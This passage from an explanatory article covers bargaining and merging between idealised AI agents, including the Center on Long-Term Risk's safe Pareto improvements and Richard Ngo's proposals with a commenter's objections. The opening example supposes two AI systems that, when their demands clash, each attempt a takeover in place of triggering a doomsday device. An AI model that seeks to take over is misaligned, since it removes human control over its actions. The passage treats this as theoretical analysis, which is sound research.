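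The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda also describes ways to make a clash less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they began with. In one example, two AI systems submit programs to negotiate over a successor's values. One program demands half and the other demands 80%, and the second will trigger a doomsday device if the demands conflict. Both programs could add a clause under which, if the demands conflict, each system attempts a takeover but neither uses the device. They keep their original demands, so they don't have to agree on what is fair. But the demands still conflict, and an agent that expects conflict to be less harmful may demand more. The agenda leaves open the question of when each agent would want to take part.

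### Merging into one agent

Agents that merged would have no reason to race each other. AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a series of ways idealised agents could merge, each meant to answer an objection to the one before.

He begins with a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of the original agents' utilities, with weights set by bargaining. This can waste gains if the original agents have different beliefs. Suppose the copies with ten hectares each disagree about the coming decade. Copy 1 thinks it has an 80% chance of being wet, and copy 2 thinks it has an 80% chance of being dry. If copy 1 gets all twenty hectares in a wet decade and copy 2 gets them in a dry one, each expects 16 hectares instead of 10. Ngo's next proposal therefore lets the weights change according to how accurately each agent predicted the future. (Here better information could remove the gain, because copies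 that came to agree about the weather would have no reason to bet.)

The second proposal misses gains from trade between agents in different universes. An agent that wants paperclips may find itself in a universe where staples are much easier to make. It would like to make staples there if agents that want staples make paperclips in universes where paperclips are easier to make. Ngo's third proposal allows for such trades. It sets the weights through bargaining in which each agent honours the commitments that "logically earlier" versions of itself, roughly those that had done less reasoning, would have made. But this starts a commitment race, since each agent wants an ever earlier version of itself to have committed to accepting only favourable deals.

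In the fourth proposal, agents also honour commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance, where they would have wanted to prevent destructive races. But like the people Rawls described, they would have no obvious basis for assigning probabilities to who they might be. Ngo's last proposal is to choose a prior that clearly favours nobody and that many kinds of agent can easily reason about. He concedes that the resulting ideal agent would be impossible to compute.

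A commenter replied that agents would then race to commit over the choice of veil instead. Suppose most minds regard five different priors as natural, and the third is slightly better for agent A. A might commit early to accepting only the third, expecting the other agents to give in. The commenter thought the proposal might still mostly work in the actual world, depending on what the agents in it are like.

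The same commenter doubted that a veil would always discourage aggression. If the powerful gain enormously from aggression and the weak lose moderately, an agent that doesn't know which it will be can still expect to gain on average. Ngo answered that aggression would then be the optimal outcome. The commenter gave the example of an agent whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips, and said that someone who wants happy people shouldn't have to give that agent everything. They disagree about whether a gain that is large on one agent's own scale should count as equally large when weighed against other agents' losses. Any weighted sum of utilities raises this problem of units.

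Copies have a better starting point than strangers, because their common ancestor is a natural candidate for the agent behind the veil. A commitment by the ancestor also avoids a race to commit first, since only one agent exists at that point. If the ancestor made no commitment, the copies may still disagree about which of its beliefs to use. Suppose that a year before the copying it thought it was equally likely to become either copy, and that on the last day it thought it had a 70% chance of becoming the one that wants forest. The later belief gives that copy more weight than the earlier one does, so each copy has a reason to be the first to commit to the date that favors it.
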